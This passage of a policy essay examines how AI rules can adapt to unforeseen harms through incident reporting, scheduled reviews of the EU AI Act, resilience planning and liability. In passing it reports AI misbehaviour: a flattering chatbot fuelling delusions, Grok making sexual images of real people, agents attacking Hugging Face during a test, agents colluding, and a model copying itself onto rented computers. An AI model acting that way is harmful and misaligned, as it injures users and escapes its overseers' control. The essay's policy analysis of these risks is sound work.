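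The first three rules should produce reports that journalists would never get, but only about harms that fit the rules' categories. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate mental-health crises would not count, even if they all had the same cause. Under the chatbot law, a company will count referrals to crisis services, which will miss a user who happily believes he is a prophet and never mentions suicide.

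The EU's definition is broad enough to include such harm if it is serious. Under the Code, though, the deadline starts only when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Developers rarely learn what happens to users after they close the app. A user's doctor might know, but has no duty to tell the developer and may never have asked the user about chatbots.

Lenz had the same difficulty with thalidomide. When he first asked mothers which drugs they had taken during pregnancy, about 20% mentioned it. After he began to suspect it and asked specifically, the figure rose to about 50%. Many of the women said they had thought it too harmless to mention. Psychiatrists could ask new patients about chatbots in the same way, now that they have a reason to. For harms that nobody suspects yet, a reporting form needs at least a blank space where people can describe what happened,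 and someone has to read the answers that fit none of the categories.

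## Rules that provide for their own review

When a monitoring team finds a harm that no rule covers, someone has to change the rules. Lawmakers can prepare for this with adaptive review, a provision that requires a rule to be reviewed on set dates or after specified events, and changed if necessary.

### The parts of an adaptive review

An adaptive review needs a date or trigger that starts it, a source of new evidence, and someone with the power to change the rule. It also needs a duty to respond to the evidence, even if officials can meet it by explaining why they are leaving the rule unchanged. Without new evidence, people mostly repeat the arguments they made when they wrote the rule. A reviewer who can't change the rule can only advise someone who can, and without a duty to respond, that person can ignore the advice.

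Several legal tools have some of these parts. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A delegated power lets a government body change specified details of a law without a new law being passed. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under an if-then commitment, like those in AI companies' safety frameworks, a specified event triggers a promised response.

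| Tool | What starts it | Source of new evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | Whatever the legislature asks for | The rule ends |
| Delegated power | An official's decision | Whatever the law tells officials to consider | The rule stays as it is |
| Regulatory sandbox | A company's application | A supervised trial | The rule stays as it is |
| If-then commitment | A named trigger | Tests for that trigger | Someone has broken a promise |

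Sandboxes mainly supply evidence. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, each member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. A regulator might learn from a sandbox that a rule doesn't suit a new product, but somebody outside the sandbox has to change the rule. Short trials also miss rare and slow harms, as staged releases do. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016, and Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it. That is good evidence that the sandbox helped companies, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the rules improved.

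### Triggers that nobody has named

An if-then commitment specifies who will act, and how, before anyone knows when the danger will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues consider this an advantage over planning that depends on forecasts, because a test result can trigger the response. But they point out that developers publish substantially different thresholds.

The commitment also does not cover dangers outside its wording. A promise to restrict any model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons, for example, would not have applied to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Planners can also foresee roughly the right danger but get an important detail wrong. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread a virus, as happened with Covid-19.

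A broader trigger could cover behaviour that nobody has imagined. For example, a company could promise to pause a release whenever its staff find that more than one conversation in 10,000 contains behaviour they can't explain. But the company might have to pause constantly, or its staff might learn to explain such behaviour away. Xavier would combine triggers with reviews every three or six months, covering incidents, near misses and changes in how much AI systems do on their own. This makes sense because a scheduled review takes place even if nobody has identified the danger.

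The two methods can be compared by how long a new harm has to wait. If harms appear at random times and reviews take place every $T$ years, a harm waits $T/2$ years on average for the next review. If a named trigger has a chance $q$ of catching the harm immediately, the average wait is

$(1-q)\dfrac{T}{2}$

If a rule is reviewed every four years, the average wait between a harm appearing and the next review is two years. Adding triggers that start a review immediately cuts the average to one year if they catch half of all harms. The triggers don't catch harms that nobody has named, so the average wait for those is still two years. Officials then need more time to change the rule.

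### How often agencies really adapt

In 1978 President Carter ordered American agencies to review their existing rules periodically, and Presidents Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton later gave similar orders. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 US initiatives for reviewing rules, most of them about health, safety or the environment. It counted an initiative as planned adaptation only if someone had committed in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review.

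Only five of the 32 initiatives qualified. The researchers excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the initiatives involved no substantive changes to rules. Six of the unconfirmed ones were promises of a review every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, and others gathered evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no one who had used the studies to adjust a rule. The researchers started from initiatives that lawyers and officials had heard of, so the share among all American rules is probably even lower.

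The five successes were the programmes for air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air programme is the most developed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Its staff summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and the head of the agency decides whether to change the limits.

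These reviews greatly changed the rules on particulate matter, the dust and soot in the air. Early policy focused on visible black smoke. Studies later linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the EPA set limits first for particles under 10 micrometres across and then for those under 2.5. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform future reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that a permanent rule discourages such research, because few people will fund work on a question that officials have already settled.

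According to US government figures, clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. By one estimate, 90% of those clean-air benefits came from controlling particulates. Particulate control would then account for about two-thirds of the total, though the uncertainty is very large.

The reviews were also late. The law called for one by the end of 1980 and another every five years, so six were due by the end of 2005. The EPA finished only three particulate reviews, in 1987, 1997 and 2006. Several of the agency's air-quality reviews began only after lawsuits led to court orders. The deadlines were still useful, because campaigners had a reason to sue when the agency missed them.

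In aviation, accidents trigger reviews instead. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, whatever its cause, so nobody has to foresee the fault. Authorities have adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations across all forms of transport. AI is harder to cover this way because many of its harms, such as a chatbot convincing a man that he is a prophet, are less obvious than a crash.

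Even a well-designed review process can falter when its funding ends. Scientists used to update American nutrition standards about every five years, but the core funding ended in 1995 and the updates became irregular.

### Whether sunset clauses end anything

A sunset clause seems to solve the problem of missed deadlines, because the rule ends if the legislature does nothing. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that about a dozen of the 36 had since repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took up a lot of legislators' time and seldom led them to abolish an important agency.

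Congress has often renewed temporary laws too. Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. But Congress did not renew the ten-year federal ban on many semi-automatic assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004.

A sunset clause forces a decision on whether to renew a rule, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has learned anything by then. A particular drawback for safety rules is that opponents can end a useful protection by blocking the renewal vote.

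### What the EU can change without a new law

The EU AI Act imposes strict duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and lists these uses in an annex. The European Commission can add a use by delegated act if it falls within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the use must also pose a demonstrable risk comparable to those of the uses already listed, and that novelty or public concern is not enough. Companion chatbots don't clearly fit any of the eight areas, so if they turned out to cause delusions on a large scale, the EU would probably need new legislation to add them.

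Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another three. They gave the Commission most of its powers to adopt these acts for five years from August 2024. Unlike powers under a sunset clause, these continue automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The 2026 amendments seem to have delayed the Commission's power to extend the high-risk list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the provision that grants this power takes effect on 2 December 2027. That would leave only 20 months of the first five-year period in which to use it.

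The Act mainly divides general-purpose AI models into ordinary models and those with systemic risk, whose developers have extra duties. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations to train it. The Commission can change this threshold by delegated act and update the criteria by which it designates individual models. It may need to change the threshold often. If training became twice as efficient each year, a model that took $10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would take only $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026. A developer could then build an equally capable model and stay well below the threshold.

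Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then investigate the model and designate it as posing systemic risk without waiting for a scheduled review, but it doesn't have to act on the alert. Because the panel can report a danger that lawmakers never considered, an alert is more flexible than most if-then commitments.

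*Article 112* of the Act sets the dates for reviews. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the bans and the list of high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider adding new high-risk areas. A report on the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029 and an assessment of its enforcement by 2 August 2031. The Commission can act on some findings itself, but others need a new law:

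| Change | Who can make it | New legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a high-risk use within a listed area | Commission | No |
| Add a new high-risk area | Parliament and Council | Yes |
| Update the threshold or criteria for systemic risk | Commission | No |
| Designate a particular model as having systemic risk | Commission | No |
| Ban a practice | Parliament and Council | Yes |
| Postpone high-risk duties | Parliament and Council | Yes |

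The first report from the annual review is dated 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force. The Commission had consulted the public, searched databases of AI incidents and asked member states for their views in May and June 2025. Most of the states at the meeting on bans saw no need to change the list, saying that the bans had applied for only three months and nobody was enforcing them yet. That is a good reason to delay judging how well the existing bans work, but a weaker reason not to look for missing ones, since a ban that doesn't exist can't produce an enforcement record.

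One member state suggested a new ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure or databases. The Commission thought other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but marked the idea for further monitoring.

### AI-made sexual images of real people

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent had to go through legislation, which is slower. On 11 December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was using AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude let users turn photographs of women into fake nudes, and its maker withdrew it within days. A few months later the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it had found online were pornographic.

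The hazard was therefore well known when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The version that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 required people to label deepfakes but did not ban the tools that make sexual ones. A separate directive gave member states until June 2027 to make sharing such images a crime.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Parliament and the Council then added a ban to the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission had proposed that bill on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI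 Act.

| Date | Event | Time since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2017 | Motherboard describes AI-made sexual videos | – |
| 13 June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act without a ban | 6 years 6 months |
| Early January 2026 | The Grok scandal | 8 years 1 month |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council adopt the ban | 8 years 7 months |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies | 9 years |

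About 90% of the delay came before the scandal. The EU then took six months to adopt the ban and gave companies almost five more months to prepare.

The Omnibus mentions the Commission's duty to keep the bans under review. But the first review report appeared less than four weeks before Parliament voted, so it can hardly have prompted the ban. Legislators were also lucky to have a suitable bill under consideration. That bill went from proposal to law in just over eight months, while the original Act took more than three years.

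The ban allows for some unforeseen developments. It covers AI systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Providers need measures to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The European Parliament and Council explain that adequate safeguards should match the state of the art, so the standard can rise as the technology improves, without an amendment to the law. But this flexibility applies only to sexual images, so a new kind of abuse would need another ban.

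### Reviews that loosen rules

Reviews can weaken rules as well as strengthen them. Some of the EPA's air-quality reviews led it to relax a limit because of new evidence.

The Digital Omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk AI. It moved the start date for uses on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. It moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months to 2 August 2028. The technical standards and national authorities were late, so companies would have struggled to work out how to comply. Legislators did not claim that these uses had proved safer than expected. The change took effect six days before the original August deadline, when careful companies had already spent money preparing for it.

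The delay could also have a permanent effect. In general, the duties apply to a system that is already on the market at the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in the middle of 2027 and stays much the same could therefore avoid duties that it would have faced under the original timetable. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

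Companies can loosen their own rules more easily because they need nobody else's agreement. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

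The new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, so it may produce more evidence than the old one, but it does less to oblige the company to act. A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the least careful developers may end up in the lead. Yet Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. An if-then commitment is much weaker if the company that made it can change the promised action as the triggering condition gets closer.

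### The costs of changing rules and of keeping them

McCray and colleagues found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted planned adaptation, and that pressure for it usually came from outside. Officials were understandably reluctant, because it is hard to make a company obey a rule that may soon disappear, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Some also said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones.

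Businesses also value stability, perhaps even more than good rules. The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start six months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. A company can plan for a fixed date more easily than for an announcement that could come at any time, but it will face the same problem again if the standards are still not ready by then.

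Frequent reviews also give the regulated companies more chances to influence the rules. These companies have the most money at stake and often hold the best evidence, while public-interest groups may struggle to contest the same rules every few years. All five of the successful American programmes dealt with this partly by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who set the rules. The accident investigators, for instance, became fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the investigators' advice.

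Politicians can undo this kind of separation. In 2018 the EPA disbanded the panel of outside specialists advising it on particulates, and two years later it left the limits unchanged. Under a new president it tightened the main annual limit by a quarter in 2024, and under the next president it asked a court to strike that limit down. Companies had to plan for these reversals, although the science had changed much less than the policy.

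A rule that never changes also has drawbacks, but they are easier to overlook. If the EPA had kept its original approach to particulates, companies might still be spending money to remove coarse dust while people breathe in the finer particles that do more harm. McCray and colleagues suggest saving planned adaptation for cases where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes are very high, and both conditions apply to general-purpose AI.

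Legislators can reduce the conflict by keeping basic duties stable and letting officials update the details. A duty to correct reported misuse could stay the same for decades, whereas a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations may need changing every year or two. The EU has broadly followed this approach, but only legislators can add a ban. That is defensible because elected politicians should answer for restricting what people may sell or use. EU treaties also allow legislators to delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law.

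As a result, the rules on the most harmful uses of AI have the slowest procedure for changing them. The Commission could speed it up by drafting a proposal whenever its annual review finds a gap, so that legislators don't have to wait for a scandal and a suitable bill.

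## Resilience and the capacity to respond

Even a fast change to the rules takes months, and an unexpected harm can continue in the meantime. The damage depends partly on resilience, the ability to limit, absorb and recover from harm whatever its cause. In *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, RAND (2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy. This priority makes sense only if the same preparations help against many different dangers.

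### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers. Resilience means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear, and learning from them. Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people understand a danger well and have a safe remedy, and resilience where they are very uncertain.

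Acting on a prediction can do harm when the prediction is wrong. In 1976, after a few soldiers in New Jersey caught a new swine influenza, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. Officials who know they can make and distribute a vaccine quickly can more safely wait for better evidence.

The argument for resilience goes roughly as follows:

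1. People cannot predict some harms in time to prevent them.
2. General capacities reduce the damage from many harms, including those nobody predicted.
3. So governments should invest in general capacities.

There is good support for the claim about prediction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that when a system has many interacting parts and little slack, nobody can foresee every way its failures might combine, so some accidents are inevitable. Companies are now adding AI agents to systems that were already like this, and the agents act faster than people can respond. (An accident can still be predictable even if accidents in general are inevitable, as the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face showed.)

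The conclusion needs more than the two premises, because money for general capacities has to come from somewhere. For the same price, a government might be able to prevent 90% of the damage from one hazard or 30% of the damage from every hazard. If the one hazard accounts for a share $s$ of all expected damage, the specific measure is better when

$0.9s > 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad s > \tfrac{1}{3}$

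General capacities are therefore the better investment when no single hazard dominates, but this depends heavily on whether they really are general. If a capacity works against only half of the expected damage, it prevents 15% of the total, and the specific measure is better whenever $s$ exceeds one-sixth.

### Britain's plans for influenza

An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register, and the government had prepared for one with a 2011 strategy and large stocks of antiviral drugs. The strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading and that trying would waste resources, so officials planned mainly to treat the sick and manage the deaths. They had no plan for nationwide testing and tracing or for a lockdown.

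Coronaviruses were a known hazard before Covid-19. One had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003, and in 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a related disease. But in its 2017 public risk register, the government expected a new infectious disease other than influenza to kill up to 100 people in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. The official inquiry found in 2024 that the government had virtually abandoned its strategy as soon as the pandemic began.

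Mengesha and colleagues say that the failure to anticipate that people without symptoms could spread the virus made the response ineffective, which is fair for the first months but too strong for the response as a whole. The antiviral drugs were useless against a coronavirus, and the stockpile of protective equipment contained no gowns. But researchers at Oxford quickly produced a vaccine by adapting a method they had already tried against MERS, and by June 2020 a trial across British hospitals had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of many patients on ventilators.

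The preparations that worked for a different disease were the ones that helped people investigate it and develop something new. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval, and it was testing widely for Covid-19 within weeks. South Korea was partly lucky that the next virus resembled the last one, but the legal power would have helped with almost any new infection.

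The same distinction applies to AI. A filter that recognises last year's scam messages is like a stock of influenza drugs, while a team that can quickly analyse an unfamiliar system is more like the hospital trial. Such a team would be useful against a misbehaving agent, but it would do little about a slow loss of skill among doctors, which may not look like an incident.

### How resilience limits damage

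The OECD's guide *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, explains that governments could put less effort into predicting probabilities and more into reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt. Three researchers wrote it with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

Reducing vulnerability often requires no forecast. According to the guide, people may know AI can help with cyberattacks without knowing how much more frequent or serious the attacks will become. A hospital can replace software that its supplier no longer updates without that estimate. But it has to know roughly where it is weak, so this approach works better for familiar weaknesses than for new ones.

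To limit the spread of harm, organisations can separate their systems, much as foresters clear strips of land to stop a fire. Jackson uses this comparison for AI incidents. If each affected organisation passes an incident to $r$ others on average, and $r$ is less than 1, one incident eventually affects about

$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \dfrac{1}{1-r}$

organisations. With $r$ at 0.9 the total is 10, and with $r$ at 0.6 it is 2.5. Cutting transmission by a third thus prevents three-quarters of the damage, whether the problem is malicious code or a faulty automatic update. Separation does not help when everybody has the same flaw from the start, as when ten employers use the same screening model. They would need different models.

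Reversible decisions are useful in economic policy as well as in releasing AI models. According to NewsGhana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook*, Bo Li of the International Monetary Fund told governments in April 2026 not to commit to one view of how fast AI will spread. He recommended policies with high option value, which leave later choices open. Unemployment insurance is a good example because it pays out more when more people lose their jobs, even if nobody foresaw the losses, and the spending falls again when they find work. A college built to train people for one occupation is much harder to undo if AI takes over that occupation.

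Spare capacity is most valuable when a system is nearly full. Imagine a team that can investigate 20 alerts a day. In a simple model where alerts arrive at random and take varying times to resolve, the average number of open alerts is

$\dfrac{\rho}{1-\rho}$

where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use. With 16 alerts a day, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the team has four open alerts on average. With 19 a day, it has 19. The work has grown by less than a fifth, but the backlog is almost five times as large. In a quiet year the unused capacity looks like waste, so managers are tempted to cut it.

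Backups are spare capacity too, as long as the same event can't destroy them all. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network in about ten days. Governments need backups for their services as well. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* mentions an apparently AI-aided cyberattack in late 2026 that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. A second way of paying benefits would help the people who depend on them, whether or not the attacker used AI.

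Finally, someone has to have the authority to act. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Somebody has to notice, and an agency with the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down has to take responsibility. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. This costs very little, yet research they cite by Chatham House, a London think tank, found that governments built such networks only during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic.

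IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an opinion article by a former OECD official, says it is still unclear who would be in charge if something went wrong with AI. It also notes that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to, as they did with the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. But the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days, so an agency founded after such an attack would come too late to stop it. Officials can also misuse emergency powers, so a law that grants them should specify when they end.

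### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to look for measures like these. It considers how society could reduce the harm from an AI ability that has already spread, and leaves aside attempts to change what AI can do or who can get it. The harm develops in stages: someone uses AI dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can intervene before each stage by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

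One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret files:

| Intervention | Example | What planners need to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | How the criminal will use AI |
| Defend | Train staff, and let very few people open sensitive files | What he is trying to reach |
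| Remedy | Keep some false documents among the real ones | What damage the theft would do |

Later interventions tend to be more general because planners need to know less about how the trouble starts. A backup generator keeps a hospital running whether a storm, a cyberattack or a malfunctioning AI agent cut the power. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could rerun an election in extreme cases if there is strong evidence that AI was used to manipulate it. Malawi used the same remedy in 2020, when it reran its presidential election after judges found widespread irregularities, including correction fluid on the results sheets.

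Later interventions also allow more harm to happen first. Rerunning an election can correct its result, but nothing can bring back people who died when a hospital lost power. Their generality is therefore worth less when the initial harm is itself the disaster.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting. In each cycle of adaptation, people identify and assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out, and measure whether it works. Because the cycle starts with a threat model, it can miss hazards nobody has identified, as ordinary risk management does. Incident reports can start the cycle after the first harm, and a society that completes it quickly will suffer fewer repeats of that harm. But Bernardi and colleagues say it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

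### Choosing capabilities without a forecast

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, and no government could afford them all. Capability-based planning, which defence ministries have used for years, lets governments choose among them without first deciding which crisis is most likely. Planners write many different scenarios and look for capabilities that would be useful in a large share of them.

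Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to AI in August 2026. They chose four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type, they built scenarios around a different set of three either-or features. For cyberattacks, the features were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval.

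They describe each capability as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about it in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government provide it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also rate how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do to others, each on a three-point scale. A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities. Mengesha and colleagues compared five, and for each rule they calculated the share of scenarios in which a capability qualifies:

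| Rule | The capability qualifies if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Helps at least partly, and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | Meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

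In the pilot, mobilising institutions and working with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first at 32%. This suggests that the most general capabilities are often not the ones that end a crisis. Coordination is useful almost everywhere, but it mainly helps people use other capabilities, so a government that could only coordinate would be unable to stop a deployed model.

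Governments would also have to prepare, because the raters thought that 12 of the 13 capabilities they assessed would usually be unavailable in time otherwise. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions could do more. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail.

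These results are very tentative. The team listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and team members did the ratings themselves. With 28 scenarios (the paper also gives the number as 29), a full assessment by one person would require

$65 \times 28 = 1{,}820$

judgments about a capability in a scenario, each with up to five ratings. Mengesha and colleagues say they lacked the person-hours, and present the numbers as an illustration. Two colleagues who agree may simply share assumptions, particularly about actions that no government has ever tried.

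They hope that if different rules keep producing similar rankings, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But the rankings agree partly because the rules are similar. Four of the five count any capability that helps at least partly, and the one that requires a decisive effect produced the different ranking. A better test would use rules with less in common and raters from outside the team.

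The method also relies on scenarios that someone has imagined. A chatbot that gradually encourages delusions in thousands of people, for example, fits none of the four types of crisis very well. Still, a capability that is useful in 20 very different scenarios is more likely to help in an unimagined one than a capability designed for a single scenario. Britain already assesses its general response capabilities (23 in 2026), but Mengesha and colleagues found that no government body is responsible for working out which ones an AI crisis would require.

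### Resilience or restrictions on release

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that people will misuse AI. They argue, however, that resilience is usually better than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by restricting what companies can release. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. A government that relied on restrictions would therefore need ever stricter ones, perhaps including licences for every capable model.

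Kapoor and Narayanan take much of their evidence from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools to great effect because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to biological attacks, which require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

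The software example is encouraging, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Suppose a restriction delays attackers by three months. A software company that needs two months to fix its systems would finish in time, but a hospital that needs 12 would still be exposed for nine. If the government paid for help that cut the hospital's time to four months, the same delay would leave it exposed for only one. In this case the restriction and the investment in resilience work well together, but the delay would achieve much less if nobody used it to prepare.

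Restrictions on release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. This counts in favour of resilience, since a company can strengthen its own defences without knowing which AI developer will make the next mistake.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain convincingly why governments nonetheless neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to improve their defences. In the United States, somebody can block or delay each of these steps. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies by executive action, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that created the risk. Resilience puts much of the cost on taxpayers and on organisations such as hospitals, which is a real objection to it as well as a political obstacle.

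Jackson offers governments a more selfish reason to invest in resilience. He considers futures between great abundance and extinction, in which AI brings large benefits but also frequent accidents. If a country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 102 to accidents, AI leaves it slightly worse off. An otherwise identical country with 5% lower losses has a net gain of about 3 units a year. The numbers are illustrative, but a modest improvement in resilience could decide whether a country benefits from AI overall.

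Jackson's reasoning does not apply to extinction. In January, before Kapoor and Narayanan's essay appeared, Krueger (2026) wrote that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks extinction could be more likely than not and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

Krueger is right that a capacity to recover is useless if nobody survives to use it. But even his estimate leaves a substantial chance that humanity survives, and resilience would then matter a great deal. Some resilience measures might also prevent the worst outcomes. Screening DNA orders, for instance, could stop an engineered pandemic before it starts. Krueger accepts that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, but he does not think they would reduce it to an acceptable level. The ban he proposes would face the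 enforcement problems that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, though people who share his estimate of the danger could reasonably think it worth attempting.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made a different objection in 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in an earlier essay that catastrophe from misaligned AI was a speculative risk and should have less influence on policy. Their critics replied that calling a risk speculative is not a good reason to set it aside. This is a fair point, because an event can be likely or severe even when there is little evidence for it yet. Collusion between AI agents, for example, was fairly speculative before it happened. But the objection doesn't show how much a government should spend on any particular speculative risk, and there are far too many to prepare for each separately.

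The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives a rough idea of what preparing for the most extreme cases would add. Of the 13 capabilities they rated, nine were already useful in scenarios that were catastrophic but not existential. The other four were the abilities to contain AI models, their deployment, their computing power and their infrastructure. To gain these, a government would need authority over AI companies and their suppliers, including the power to shut systems down, which it can't get by strengthening hospitals and schools. It would also have to decide in advance who may use that authority.

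## Legal responsibility for harm nobody foresaw

People may still have injuries or losses after a government shuts down a dangerous AI system, and courts then have to decide who pays. Negligence law requires victims to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability even a careful defendant may have to pay. Strict liability therefore seems better suited to harm nobody foresaw, although despite its name it does not cover all such harm.

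### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The ship's operators could have foreseen that oil would foul the slipways, but the trial judge found that they could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled that they did not have to pay for the fire damage. A negligent defendant is normally liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

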